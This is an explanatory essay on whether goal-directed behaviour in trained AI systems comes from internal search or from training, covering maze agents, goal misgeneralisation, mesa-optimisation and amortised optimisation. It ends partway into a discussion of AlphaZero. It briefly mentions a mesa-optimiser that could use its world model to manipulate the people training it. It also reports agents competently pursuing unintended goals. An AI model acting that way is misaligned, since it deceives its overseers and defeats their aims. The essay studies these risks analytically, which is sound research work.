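# Whether goal-directed behaviour in trained systems comes from search or from the training feedback loop

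## Trained policies, search, and the question of where goals come from

Goal-directed behaviour reliably brings about some outcome even as circumstances vary. Many machine-learning systems show it. For example, a program trained on mazes reaches the target in new mazes, and a language model set to repair software keeps working until the tests pass. Two different kinds of computation can produce this behaviour. In search, the system generates several possible actions or plans when it acts, evaluates where each would lead, and chooses on that basis. In a trained response, the system computes its action directly from the situation without comparing options. It takes that action because training reinforced it in similar situations. The two can produce identical behaviour in circumstances that resemble training but may produce different behaviour in unfamiliar ones, so AI safety researchers want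 to know which of them a given system relies on.

### Networks, policies and training

A neural network is a large mathematical function built from layers of simple arithmetic. Each layer combines the numbers it receives according to adjustable weights, called parameters, and passes the results, called activations, to the next layer. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a fairly small network with 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers, which scan an image patch by patch. The network takes a picture of a maze and outputs a probability for each possible move. About halfway through, it represents the picture as 32,768 activations, arranged in 128 grids of 16 by 16. Each new picture changes the activations but not the parameters.

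The policy is the rule, stored in the parameters, that determines what the system does given what it observes. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) write it as π_θ(a | s), the probability that a system with parameters θ takes action a in situation s. For a maze agent, the action is one step up, down, left or right. For a language model, the situation is the text so far, and the action is the next word or part of a word.

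A reward is a number that scores what the policy did. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) gave maze agents +1 for reaching the target object, which ended the episode, and −0.1 for every other step. A six-step route therefore totals 0.5, a ten-step route totals 0.1, and wandering until the 200-step limit totals −20. In reinforcement learning, the current policy plays many episodes, an algorithm adjusts its parameters to make better-scoring choices more likely, and the cycle repeats. Brown and Young ran this training loop for 3 million steps per stage. Leading language models also go through reinforcement learning, but only after earlier stages in which they learn to predict text and imitate worked examples.

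Training ends when engineers freeze the parameters. At run time the network only turns observations into actions. In these mazes the agent receives an image of 128 by 128 pixels but not the reward, so whatever steers it must be in the parameters and the activations they produce. Nobody wrote these by hand. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

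### Three policies in one maze

In a hypothetical T-shaped maze, an agent starts at the foot of the stem, and a long back passage joins the far ends of the two arms. In every training episode, a piece of yellow cheese lies at the far end of the left arm. The agent receives an overhead image of the whole maze. The rewards follow Brown and Young's scheme, so the direct route through the left arm earns the most reward.

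Suppose three training runs produce three different policies. The turning policy goes up the stem and turns left. The colour policy moves towards whatever is yellow. The searching policy traces several routes through the maze, predicts where each one ends and how long it is, and takes the shortest that ends at cheese. During training, all three walk up, turn left and collect the same reward, so we can't tell them apart by their scores, but we can by making two changes to the maze.

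| | Cheese moved to the right arm | Cheese on the left, wall across the left arm |
|---|---|---|
| Turning policy | Turns left and finds nothing | Turns left and stops at the wall |
| Colour policy | Turns right and gets the cheese | Heads left and stops at the wall |
| Searching policy | Turns right and gets the cheese | Turns right and reaches the cheese by the back passage |

When the cheese moves, the colour policy behaves exactly as the searching policy does, even though it evaluates no routes. Following a moved goal therefore rules out a fixed habit, such as turning left, but does not prove that a policy is searching.

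The wall is a better test because every step into the right arm takes the agent farther from the yellow patch, so a policy that only approaches yellow would not enter it. *Solving the detour problem in navigation* (Spiers and Gilbert, 2015) makes the same distinction for animals. If the goal is visible along another open path, simple approach is enough, but otherwise a detour may require moving away from the goal first. Even a successful detour could be misleading, though, if the training mazes had contained thousands of walls in different places. A network could then have learned a direct response to each common arrangement, and it would go round this wall without comparing anything.

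The turning and colour policies have real counterparts. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained one agent on mazes in which the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the agent ignored it and went to the corner. They trained another agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Both agents kept their skill at navigating mazes but used it to reach an unintended target. This is called goal misgeneralisation.

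Psychologists who studied rats in the 1940s made a similar mistake. Goodman (2021) tells the history in *Place vs. Response Learning*. Edward Tolman held that rats learn where the food is and work out how to get there, while Clark Hull held that they learn to make particular movements in response to particular stimuli. Blodgett and McCutchan trained rats in a cross-shaped maze where either kind of learning would lead to the food, with a single reflective disc outside as a landmark. They then moved the disc to the other side of the room. Rats that followed it counted as "place" learners, which supported Tolman's view. But as Goodman notes, running towards one conspicuous object may be a stimulus-response habit. Later experimenters surrounded the maze with many landmarks and tested each rat from the opposite starting arm, so that returning to the same place required the opposite turn.

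Khamassi and Humphries (2012), in *Integrating cortico-limbic-basal ganglia architectures*, conclude from this literature that the important distinction is how an animal uses information, not whether the information concerns a place or a cue. A model-free learner stores a value for each action in each situation and acts on those values. A model-based learner also stores which situation follows from which action, so it can work through the consequences before it moves. An animal could use either method with landmarks or with a single lamp. Similarly, a policy that goes to the yellow cheese could be searching for routes to yellow things, so its preference for yellow doesn't show how it chooses its steps.

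### How a behaviour arose and what computes it

The phrase "where goals come from" covers two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is how a behaviour came to exist. The answer is the same for the turning, colour and searching policies, because the training loop produced each of them by rewarding episodes that ended at the cheese. The second is what computation picks the next move now, and that answer differs between the policies. Evidence that reward shaped a behaviour therefore does not count against search, and finding search inside a network does not show that its goal came from anywhere other than training.

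Brown and Young trained 108 agents, most of them on one target object and then on another, and tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, many of which it had never seen. Features of the first target still attracted agents after the second stage of training. The agents' choices were also fairly consistent. When Brown and Young gave each object a single score per agent, the scores predicted which of two objects the agent would reach more often in about 90% of held-out pairs. These results are good evidence that training history leaves orderly preferences behind. They are hardly evidence about mechanism, because the same kind of ranking would result from either a graded pull towards certain colours and shapes or a planner that valued each object and worked out routes to it.

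The essay *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* observes that a maze-solver might run on good rules of thumb or on depth-first search, which follows one path to its end and then backs up to try the next. A reader objected in the comments that the internal difference would be irrelevant if the two solvers behaved alike in every situation, and that in practice they match only in situations where someone has trained or tested them. The objection seems right, and it gives the best reason to care about the mechanism, because knowing the mechanism helps to predict behaviour in situations nobody has tried.

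Answering either question can help answer the other. Barez and colleagues report an argument by the researcher Naomi Saphra that anyone who examines only the finished network may misjudge the function or origin of its structures. A component that looks like part of a planner might be left over from an earlier stage of training, when it did something else.

A system can also combine search with trained responses. In experiments that Goodman reviews, rats trained for a short time in the cross-shaped maze mostly returned to the place where the food had been, and after much more training mostly repeated the old turn. Temporarily switching off the hippocampus, a brain region involved in spatial memory, made rats repeat the turn. Switching off part of the striatum, a region that links stimuli to movements, made them go to the place. The same animals evidently had both ways of choosing, although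 Khamassi and Humphries list lesion studies that do not fit such a clean division between the two regions. *Interactions of spatial strategies producing generalization gradient and blocking* describes a simulated animal that also has both, with a trained gating network that determines whether a cue-follower or a route-planner controls the next movement. An artificial network could also mix the two within one decision, for instance by using a trained response to select a few routes and then comparing only those.

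Whether a policy has several goals is a separate question from whether it uses several mechanisms. Mini and colleagues studied a maze network that had been trained with cheese near the top right corner. In new mazes, it sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. Across about 5,000 mazes, they could predict which it would do with 82.4% accuracy from three distances, such as how far the cheese was from the point where the paths divided. Always guessing "cheese" would have been right 71.4% of the time. So one policy had two targets, and the layout of the maze helped to determine which one it pursued. These figures can't show whether the network compared routes to either target.

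### Four tools for looking inside

Since behaviour leaves so much open, researchers also examine activations. Four techniques do most of the work in the studies that bear on search.

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to read one piece of information from the activations in a layer of a network, such as whether the cheese is to the left or the right. It bases its guess on a weighted sum of the activations and doesn't change the network. High accuracy on new examples shows that the information is present at that layer in an easily readable form.

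In activation patching, researchers run the network on two inputs, such as one maze with the cheese on the left and one with it on the right. They copy chosen activations from one run into the other and measure how much the output changes. If copying activations from the "cheese on the right" run into the other run lowers the probability of turning left, those activations influence the choice.

Ablation removes part of the computation, often by setting activations to zero or to their average value. If the behaviour gets worse, that part was contributing to it. If nothing changes, the result is ambiguous, because networks often carry the same information along several routes.

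Steering changes a network's activations while it runs, from h to h + αv, where h is the list of activations, v is a chosen direction and α is the strength of the push. Researchers often obtain v by subtracting the average activations in examples of one behaviour from those in examples of another. A predictable change in behaviour is evidence of causal influence, but it does not by itself explain the mechanism, because the push can disturb several things at once.

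A successful probe doesn't show how a network makes decisions. The turning policy's input is a picture with cheese in it, so a probe on the early layers could probably report the cheese's position with high accuracy, even though none of the policy's moves depend on that position. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, identified this disconnect as a main weakness of the method. Because the researcher trains the probe separately from the network, it can pick up information that the network's own later layers ignore. A powerful enough probe may even work out the answer itself from simpler information in the layer. One check is to train the same probe on randomly assigned labels. If it does nearly as well on those, its accuracy on the real labels means little.

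Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found the mismatch in a network that counts the objects in an image. In its final layers, probes could read the total count from the image patches containing objects with over 90% accuracy, but patching those activations no longer changed the network's answer. In the middle layers, probes recovered the count poorly from the same patches, but copying a single object's activations from a two-object image into a one-object image changed the answer from one to two. The experiment used one small network and synthetic pictures of black rectangles, so it is weak evidence of how common such mismatches are. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a similar result in language models judging factual statements. Ablating features that mattered to both the probe and the model flipped the model's output far more often than ablating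 the same number of features that mattered only to the probe.

Mini and colleagues inspected the 128 grids by eye and found 11 whose activity marked the position of the cheese. When they replaced these activations with ones from a maze where the cheese was elsewhere, the network's most likely move at the dividing point changed in 40% of 200 mazes, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same position in both mazes. Raising just one of the 32,768 activations often sent the agent towards the matching part of the maze. The network therefore uses this information to choose its moves. But the colour policy would respond to such edits too, because it also heads for wherever its activations place the target. To establish search, researchers need evidence that the network compares alternatives, and of how it evaluates them to choose one.

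## How researchers have defined search and its alternatives

Researchers have to agree on what counts as comparing alternatives before anyone can show that a network does it. Most of the argument starts from a 2019 definition under which a system optimises only if it runs an internal search. Critics have since objected that this definition excludes capable systems that steer towards goals without searching, and that the boundary between search and other processes is unclear.

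### Optimisers and bottle caps

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls a system an optimiser if it is "internally searching through a search space" for items that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". The items may be outputs, plans, strategies or whole policies. Whether a system meets this definition depends on the algorithm it runs, not on what it achieves.

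Hubinger and colleagues give a bottle cap as an example of something that doesn't meet their definition of an optimiser. It reliably keeps water in the bottle, but it runs no algorithm. Its designer did the optimising, by considering possible tools and picking one that would hold water. The researchers put image classifiers in the same group. Training gave these networks a low error rate, but they generally don't optimise anything when they label a picture.

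Training itself meets the definition of an optimiser in "Risks from Learned Optimization", because the learning algorithm searches through possible parameters for ones that score well. The paper calls this algorithm the base optimiser and its standard the base objective, which in reinforcement learning is usually the expected total reward. If the trained network also searches, it is a second optimiser, called a mesa-optimiser, and the standard it uses is its mesa-objective. The term "mesa-optimiser" refers to the whole network, not to a smaller agent inside it. Programmers choose only the base objective, and the mesa-objective is whatever happened to produce good scores in training.

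Of the three policies in the T-shaped maze, only the searching policy could be a mesa-optimiser. Its mesa-objective might be short routes to cheese or short routes to yellow things, since both would have earned the same reward. The colour policy has no mesa-objective, although an observer could fairly describe it as trying to reach yellow. Hubinger and colleagues call an objective inferred from behaviour in this way a behavioural objective. Formally, it is the reward function that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover from an agent's choices. Every object has a behavioural objective, though an accurate one may be useless. The bottle cap's could be a function that equals 1 when the cap does what it in fact does and 0 otherwise.

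The paper insists on search because of a worry that a system might competently pursue the wrong objective in unfamiliar conditions. It assumes that a searching system will pursue something coherent in those conditions, but says in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for this. One author later explained the intuition that a system that picks the highest-scoring option will keep doing so when the input is strange, whereas a system of direct responses may stop working. The author had fairly low confidence in this argument. The yellow-gem agent described earlier also gives reason to doubt it, since a policy that only approached yellow could have behaved just as coherently.

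Humans are also a difficult case for the definition. Hubinger and colleagues compare training to evolution, which produced both plants, which follow ready-made heuristics, and humans, whose brains run goal-directed optimisation that lets them build computers or decide not to have children. Some readers replied that humans would fail the definition, because presumably no part of the brain stores an explicit objective that the rest maximises. If that is right, the second condition is too strict, because it excludes the example that best motivates the theory.

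### Selection and control

The alignment researcher Abram Demski (2019), in *Selection vs Control*, replied that the definition covers only one of two things that people call optimisation. In what he calls selection, which is the same as search, a process can produce any option from a space of possibilities, gets feedback on how good the option is, and tries again. Only the final output matters. In control, the system has only one path, so it can't try several and keep the best. A heat-seeking missile, for example, reads its sensors and adjusts its flight, and each adjustment affects what it can do next.

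Demski goes through five cases, from the inanimate to the clearly agent-like. A bottle cap has no meaningful sensors and no actuators. A thermostat senses the temperature and corrects it. Real thermostats store a target temperature, but a more complicated device could spread its corrections over so many sensors and actuators that no single part held the target. Demski likens a plant to a very complex thermostat, because it achieves complicated results in complicated surroundings and has no apparent stored target.

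A guided missile may go further and keep a simple model of the world that tracks its target's position. Demski wasn't sure how real missiles work, but supposed that they calculate a course from formulas. Such a missile would represent its goal and calculate how to reach it, but it would fall outside the 2019 definition because it never compares courses. A chess program is also a controller, since it has to play each game well and every move matters. But it picks its moves by examining many continuations, so it is a controller with a search inside. Demski thought that systems start to look like agents somewhere before this stage.

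The missile is the most useful of the five for interpreting networks because it has both a goal representation and a world model but does not search. Finding a map of the maze alongside the cheese-tracking activations in Mini and colleagues' network would therefore not establish that the network searches.

The chess program can be judged as a search, by whether it finds the best move according to its model of the game, or as a controller, by whether it wins. A system can succeed as a search but fail as a controller when its model is wrong, so search does not guarantee effective behaviour. For example, a maze agent that searches using a faulty map could choose the best route on the map and walk into a wall.

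Demski tried several ways to separate selection from control and found exceptions to each. Accurate feedback doesn't distinguish selection, because chess programs rely on rough evaluations of positions, and a thermostat with perfect information would still be a controller. It also isn't enough that earlier choices leave later options unchanged. In a bandit problem, a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown payouts and can try any of them at any time, as in a search. Demski still classed this as control, because the gambler keeps every win and loss along the way. His best candidate was that selection is judged only by the end result and control by every step, but natural selection doesn't fit, because it seems to work step by step with no separate trial period.

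He ended by suggesting that selection and control may be two ways of analysing a system rather than two kinds of system. Calling something a controller describes its effect on the world, not how it works inside, so "control" is a poor opposite for "search". The better contrast is between controllers that search and controllers that don't. When training has produced a controller that doesn't search, its behaviour is a trained response.

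### Networks that go on learning

Demski returned to the subject after OpenAI released the language model GPT-3 in 2020, and asked whether trained networks that steer like thermostats should count as mesa-optimisers. He called these networks mesa-controllers, and used the term mesa-searchers for networks that search. A mesa-searcher could use its world model to work out how to manipulate the people training it. A mesa-controller at first sounded less worrying because it doesn't plan in this way. Demski used a third term, mesa-learners, for trained networks that don't fit neatly into either category because their performance keeps improving after engineers freeze the parameters.

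His main case was a set of reinforcement-learning experiments on bandit problems. Each episode presented a new problem, and the agent didn't know which slot machine paid best. The trained agent tried several machines, then stuck with the best one. Since the parameters no longer changed, the record of what had paid off had to be in the activations. A reader objected that the policy was simply responding to what it observed, as a program that plays the video game Pong responds to the position of the ball, and that this was almost no evidence of search.

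The objection is right about search, but Demski's weather example shows that the difficulty remains. If rain always lasts exactly two days, a trained predictor learns to forecast more rain after the first wet day, and nobody would say that it is learning anything new when it makes that forecast. The example can then be changed in steps, first by varying the length of wet spells and then by letting the pattern itself drift, so that rain sometimes alternates with sun and sometimes comes in long runs. To forecast well, the predictor now has to pick up the current pattern from recent days. Its fixed rule has come to resemble a general learning method, although no single step introduced a new kind of mechanism.

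Language models raise the same problem. GPT-3 did better at arithmetic when its input included a few worked examples. It might have been learning arithmetic from them, or it might only have recognised that the text called for arithmetic, which it had already learned in training. Either way, learning at run time is separate from search, so flexible behaviour is weaker evidence of search than it may seem. A chess program can search without learning between games, and a network can adapt to a new slot machine without searching, by applying a learned rule for updating its behaviour.

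### Two meanings of "selection"

In May 2026 Raymond Douglas, a researcher who works on agency and optimisation, used nearly the same word for something else. *Optimisation: Selective versus Predictive* calls an entity predictive if its behaviour follows from predictions about how to reach an outcome, and selective if some process selected its behaviour because it reached that outcome. A hacker who works out how to enter a secure system is predictive, and bacteria that evolve resistance to antibiotics are selective. Among AI methods, Douglas lists tree search in Connect Four as predictive and gradient descent on Atari games as selective. He counts AlphaZero, a game-playing program that trains on the results of its own play, as a mixture.

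Demski uses "selection" to mean search, whereas Douglas uses "selective" to mean shaped by a process such as training. A network that runs on trained responses is therefore selective in Douglas's sense, even though it does no selection in Demski's.

Douglas argues that people who mistake a selective product for a predictive one will expect it to cope with new conditions better than it does, and will see intentions where there are none. They may also underestimate how much optimisation went into it, because the computation happened earlier and is no longer visible. These warnings are useful but apply only to products of selection that don't themselves predict. Douglas grants that every predictive optimiser came out of a selective process, so a network that searches was produced by selection even though it works by prediction.

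Readers of the essay also disputed whether gradient descent is selective. One pointed out that natural selection needs a varied population, some of which survives. Gradient descent instead nudges the parameters of a single network in the direction that most improves the score, without rejecting any candidates. Another replied that gradient descent can still be seen as selecting among all the possible small steps, and that both processes work locally, with little or no foresight.

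In a simple model, natural selection with tiny mutations changes parameters in the same average direction as gradient training. Let f(θ) be the score of a network, or the fitness of an organism, with parameters θ. Gradient training replaces θ with θ + η∇f(θ), where ∇f(θ) is the direction of steepest improvement and η is a small step size. (It is called gradient descent because it usually reduces an error instead of raising a score.) The model of natural selection adds a random mutation δ, equally likely to point in any direction, and keeps the mutant with a probability that rises with its fitness advantage. For a tiny mutation, that advantage is about δ · ∇f(θ), so only the part of δ along ∇f(θ) affects survival. The remaining parts of the surviving mutations cancel on average, so the average step points along ∇f(θ).

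The two processes therefore move in the same average direction, provided that mutations are tiny and favour no direction and that the fitness function stays fixed. Their individual steps still differ, because the noise comes from random mutations in the evolutionary process and from estimating the gradient on a small sample of data in ordinary network training. The first reader's point also still holds, because gradient descent reaches its step without trying the alternatives. The same puzzle can arise inside a network that improves a single draft plan little by little.

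### Clean and messy goals

Under the 2019 definition, the objective is also separate from the machinery that pursues it. Joe Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, calls this clean goal-directedness. A clean system has a "goal slot" and a goal-pursuing engine, which includes its world model, reasoning and other abilities. Training could put a different goal in the slot, and the engine would pursue that instead. In a messy system, goal-directed behaviour comes from a tangle of heuristics, impulses and desires that particular situations trigger, and it is hard to separate the goals from the beliefs and skills.

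Carlsmith relates messiness to what philosophers call "sphexish" behaviour, which looks purposeful until conditions change slightly. The term comes from a digger wasp known for repeating a fixed routine. He treats this as a matter of degree and puts humans in the middle. People can reason out how to do an unfamiliar task, but they also grab a cookie without deciding to when they pass the jar. A bond trader with good rules of thumb will often beat one who reasons through every trade, though the same rules might fail in another market.

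His example of two workers on a factory farm shows why the distinction matters for changing a system's goals. One loves the work, and the other is an animal-rights advocate who wants the wages to give to animal charities. They are equally intelligent and fit, but the advocate will probably do the job worse, because compassion affects what he notices and how roughly he handles the animals. The advocate's values and abilities are partly the same thing. In a network like this, nobody could replace the goal and expect the skills to stay the same.

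The distinction between clean and messy goal-directedness doesn't correspond exactly to the one between search and trained response. Demski's missile could store its target's position in one place, where an engineer could change it, without comparing possible courses. A person choosing a holiday may compare several plans using a shifting mixture of wishes that no one could locate in one place. Carlsmith also warns against confusing levels of description, since even the cleanest goal-directed computation consists of small operations that aren't themselves goal-directed. Finding only simple rules in individual parts of a network therefore doesn't rule out a search that those parts carry out together.

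### Whether anyone can look for search

NicholasKees and janus (2022), in *Searching for Search*, set out to find search in language models and concluded that "we don't even know what 'search' is". They could easily recognise it in standard algorithms such as A*, which finds routes by extending the partial path that looks most promising, judged by its length so far and an estimate of the distance left. Such algorithms tend to generate candidate solutions, evaluate them, and use the evaluations to narrow down the options.

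People often search differently, by considering parts of solutions, or constraints on solutions, in a much smaller space than that of all possible plans. Chess masters remember positions by treating familiar groups of pieces as single units, an advantage that disappears when the pieces are placed at random. They can also look for threats first, since any good plan has to deal with those. Someone planning a long trip can work out that it will involve a flight, and so a journey to the airport, before thinking about the details of the destination.

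A chess network might search by comparing threats rather than complete sequences of moves, which makes failed attempts to find search hard to interpret. If researchers train probes to read complete sequences of moves from the network and find none, they have tested only whether it stores candidates in a format that their method can detect, as NicholasKees and janus point out.

A looser definition can include too much. The researcher Alex Flint defines an optimising system as one that moves predictably towards a small set of target states from a wide range of starting points, even when disturbed. Applied to what happens inside a network, this seems to include an image classifier, which takes in a vast variety of pictures and narrows each one, layer by layer, to a single label. Measuring the amount of narrowing doesn't show whether a system searched either. Picking one solution out of 2^N possibilities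 takes N bits of optimisation, so finding one route among 1,024 takes ten bits, whether the system compared the routes or had already learned the answer.

A later definition tried to cover three different methods: generating options at random and discarding the bad ones, improving one option step by step, and repeatedly halving the set of options. It defined search as a process that starts with sets of actions, outcomes or intermediate points, keeps producing new sets from them, and ends with one action. Its author called this useless as a guide to what to look for, and suggested looking for component steps such as evaluating and comparing. That seems better, because a component step is specific enough for an experiment to find or fail to find, and finding several together would make a strong case for search.

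### A working test

The features that NicholasKees and janus found in standard algorithms give a three-part test for search. First, the system must represent at least two different candidate actions, plans, or parts of plans in a single situation. Second, it must compute how good the result of each candidate would be. Third, its choice must depend on these evaluations. If researchers worsen one candidate's evaluation and change nothing else, the system should become less likely to choose that candidate.

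The chess program passes all three parts of the test. Demski's missile fails the first part because it calculates only one course, and the turning and colour policies fail it too. A network also fails if it has learned to go straight from a problem to a good answer, which researchers call amortised optimisation. Unlike the 2019 definition, the test doesn't require an explicit objective, so a network whose standards are spread across many heuristics could pass without being a mesa-optimiser in the original sense.

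Several kinds of system are doubtful cases of search. Some game-playing networks estimate the future reward of each available move, and the program then takes the move with the highest estimate. This resembles search because the system scores candidates and chooses among them, but the network may have learned the estimates directly in training, without working out where any move leads. Counting this as search would mean counting a great many simple agents too, so a convincing case needs evidence that the system uses predicted consequences to evaluate its options at run time. The bandit-playing agent is doubtful for a similar reason if it keeps a running average for each machine and picks the highest.

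A network that repeatedly improves one draft plan is harder to classify. It may never hold two candidates at once, yet each version replaces the last because it is better. If the network keeps a change only after checking that it helps, it is comparing two versions, which counts as search under the test. If it applies a learned correction without checking, the case is as unclear as gradient descent. A constraint-based system can eliminate whole regions of possible plans without representing any one plan, so it passes the test only if constraints count as parts of plans.

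Whether a language model counts as searching can depend on where one draws the boundary of the system. A network can assign a probability to every possible next word without comparing what the words would lead to, though one reader of this literature took this to be a search over words. When someone asks the same model to write down ten options, rate them and pick the best, the written procedure can meet all three parts of the definition, even if no single step of the network's computation does.

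## How training can produce goal-directed behaviour without search

A policy can fail all three parts of this test and still reach its target reliably, because the test covers only what happens at run time. Training may already have tried the alternatives, scored them and adjusted the parameters, so the finished policy doesn't need to compare them.

### One update at a junction

Suppose an agent stands at a junction where it can turn left or right. Its whole policy consists of two numbers, H(left) and H(right), called preferences. A formula called softmax turns them into probabilities:

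π(a) = exp(H(a)) / [exp(H(left)) + exp(H(right))]

The agent picks a direction at random with these probabilities and receives a reward R. The training algorithm then changes both preferences:

H(a) ← H(a) + α(R − b)(1[a = A] − π(a))

Here A is the direction the agent took, α is the step size, and b is a baseline, the level of reward that counts as neutral. The term 1[a = A] equals 1 for the direction taken and 0 for the other. This rule is about the simplest policy-gradient method. *Gradient-Bandit Algorithms* (2023) derives it in a set of lecture slides that follows Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook.

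Suppose a left turn earns a reward of 1 and a right turn earns 0, with a step size of 1 and a baseline of 0. The preferences H(left) and H(right) both start at 0, so each direction has a probability of 0.50. The agent turns left and is rewarded. H(left) rises by 1 × 1 × (1 − 0.50) = 0.50, and H(right) falls by the same amount. Softmax now gives left a probability of 0.73. The agent turns left again and is rewarded again. H(left) rises by only 1 − 0.73 = 0.27, to 0.77, and H(right) falls to −0.77. The probability of left is now 0.82.

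On average, these steps follow the slope of the expected reward. At this junction the expected reward is π(left), and its slope with respect to H(left) is π(left) × (1 − π(left)), or 0.25 at the start. The agent initially turns left half the time. Each left turn raises H(left) by 0.50 and a right turn leaves it unchanged, so the average change is also 0.25. The algorithm produces these changes by sampling actions and multiplying, without calculating the slope.

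After two updates, the policy consists of the numbers 0.77 and −0.77. Neither number represents the cheese or the reward, and nothing in the policy predicts what follows a left turn. Reward entered training only as a multiplier in the updates. If someone moved the cheese to the right after training, the agent would still turn left 82% of the time. Nobody has written a goal into this policy, though an observer who repeatedly saw the agent collect cheese might infer one. Whether language models trained this way come to pursue reward is a separate question.

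The choice of baseline affects how the agent learns. In the textbook version, b is the average of all rewards so far, including the latest. If the first two rewards were both 1, each would equal the average and change nothing. If the agent next turned right and earned 0, the average would be 2/3, and the update would lower H(right) by 1/3 and raise H(left) by 1/3. The right turn would therefore raise the probability of turning left from 0.50 to 0.66.

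The comparison between left and right therefore takes place across episodes, in the training loop, and it can go wrong there. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, describe the plain policy-gradient update as self-reinforcing. It credits only actions the agent samples, so the agent may settle on one before it has found the best. Suppose a right turn would have earned 5. After two lucky left turns, the agent turns right on only 18% of its visits, and with a baseline of 0, every further left turn makes right turns rarer.

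### From a habit to a target

This two-number policy is a bare habit. One input is enough to turn it into something that follows a target. Let x be 1 when the yellow cheese is on the left and −1 when it is on the right, and let H(left) = w·x and H(right) = 0, with the weight w starting at 0. For a policy with parameters θ, the general form of the update is

θ ← θ + α(R − b)∇_θ log π_θ(A | s)

where the last term is the direction in parameter space that most increases the log-probability of the action just taken. After a rewarded left turn, this adds x(1 − π(left)) to w.

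Suppose the agent is trained on a single episode, in which the cheese is on the left and turning left is rewarded. The weight becomes 0.5, and the probability of turning left towards the cheese rises to 0.62. If the cheese is then moved to the right, H(left) becomes −0.5 and the agent turns right with a probability of 0.62, although it has never been rewarded for turning right. A second rewarded left turn would raise both probabilities to 0.71. This is a small version of the colour policy in the T-shaped maze. The agent follows the cheese to a new position because the update changed a weight that applies wherever the cheese is.

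A real network uses the same millions of weights in many situations, so each update affects behaviour in situations the agent has not met. In a longer maze, the algorithm also credits earlier steps with the reward that followed, so it reinforces a turn made ten steps before the cheese as well as the last one. Training can therefore build up long, flexible chains of behaviour, but the policy may also come to depend on any feature that correlated with reward, such as the colour of the cheese.

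### Optimising beforehand or on the spot

Beren Millidge contrasted amortised optimisation with direct optimisation in Conjecture's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, written while he worked at that AI safety company. A direct optimiser meets a problem x and looks for the best answer to it there and then:

g(x) = argmin over y in Y of L(x, y)

Y is the set of possible answers, L(x, y) measures how bad answer y is for problem x, and argmin picks out the answer with the lowest value. An amortised optimiser does its minimising during training:

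φ* = argmin over φ of E[ℓ(y, f_φ(x))], and afterwards g(x) = f_φ*(x)

E is the average over a dataset of problems x paired with good answers y. Training finds the parameters φ* that make the network's outputs f_φ(x) match those answers most closely, as measured by ℓ. When a new problem arrives, the system only evaluates the function. Both formulas contain an argmin, but the second is over parameters, and training computes it before the new problem arrives.

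These formulas are close to the versions a reader proposed in the comments. Millidge's own formulas come from Bayesian statistics, where the answer is a set of quantities θ that explain the data x. The direct formula is θ* = argmin_θ KL[q(θ; x) ‖ p(x, θ)], where KL measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and the amortised formula is θ* = argmin_φ E[L(θ*, f_φ(x))]. The reader pointed out two slips, which don't undermine the idea: the direct formula compares a distribution over θ with a joint distribution over x and θ, and the amortised formula minimises over φ but calls the result θ.

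Policy-gradient training has no dataset of correct answers, so it fits the second formula only loosely. Millidge still classes it as amortised because the reward is used only to update the policy. He links the distinction to the one between model-free and model-based learning. He thinks people use both, acting on habit when a task is familiar or they are under mental load, and planning when a task is new and they have the energy.

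One example from the comments applies two kinds of optimisation to the same objective. Suppose developers have a reward model, a network that scores a language model's answers. They can generate many answers to each question and keep the one with the highest score, which is direct optimisation. Or they can use reinforcement learning on those scores to train the language model until its first answer tends to score well, which is amortised optimisation. The first method needs extra computation for every question, while the second needs it only during training.

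Extra computing time lets a direct optimiser examine more candidates or look further ahead, and with unlimited time it would find the best answer according to its objective. A chess program that searches a tree of moves needs only the rules and enough computation to play well. An amortised player would have to learn from millions of games, and once trained, it gives the same answer however long its opponent waits. More computation in training brings it closer to the best predictor for its data, which is not the same as the best answer. Millidge gives the example of a language model asked for a textbook from the year 2100 that solves the alignment problem. Better training on today's internet would make the model better at writing what people today might imagine such a book would say.

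Millidge qualified the claim about unlimited time in the comments. Extra time helps a searching system only to the extent that its model of the world is accurate, because small errors in the model's predictions grow quickly as the plan gets longer. Practical planners therefore look a little way ahead, act, observe and plan again.

On unfamiliar inputs, a direct optimiser may act quite differently from how it has before if it calculates that doing so is better. An amortised system's behaviour depends on how well its learned function generalises, and Millidge expected it to stay close to what the system did in training. He thought developers could in theory characterise that behaviour before deployment, and that amortised systems were likely to be much safer overall.

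Several readers disputed this. One argued that extra computation in reinforcement learning usually goes towards gathering more experience rather than fitting a fixed dataset more closely. An agent that explores enough will find the same undesirable solutions as a direct optimiser, and will learn them if they earn reward. Keeping the agent predictable would then require pruning its experience, which could be as hard as pruning a search. Another reader asked why misgeneralisation should be predictable at all. Scaling laws forecast how a network's error falls on data like its training data, but nobody can list all the unfamiliar situations it might meet. The maze agents that went to an empty corner or chose a yellow gem support the second objection, since both stayed close to their training and still ended up somewhere their designers hadn't intended.

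A third objection is that a network trained by amortised optimisation might itself have learned to search. The post mostly treats trained networks as amortised optimisers and discusses mesa-optimisation only in a postscript. Millidge granted that a network could learn to search, but thought that a fixed number of layers, with no way to loop or branch, made a powerful internal search hard to build. A commenter replied, reasonably it seems, that nobody knows what architecture a direct optimiser needs.

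### Networks trained on the results of search

The two kinds of optimisation work together in AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength at chess, Go and shogi. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a network that takes a position and outputs a probability p for each move and a value v that estimates the result of the game. Ordinary code outside the network runs a tree search that uses both outputs.

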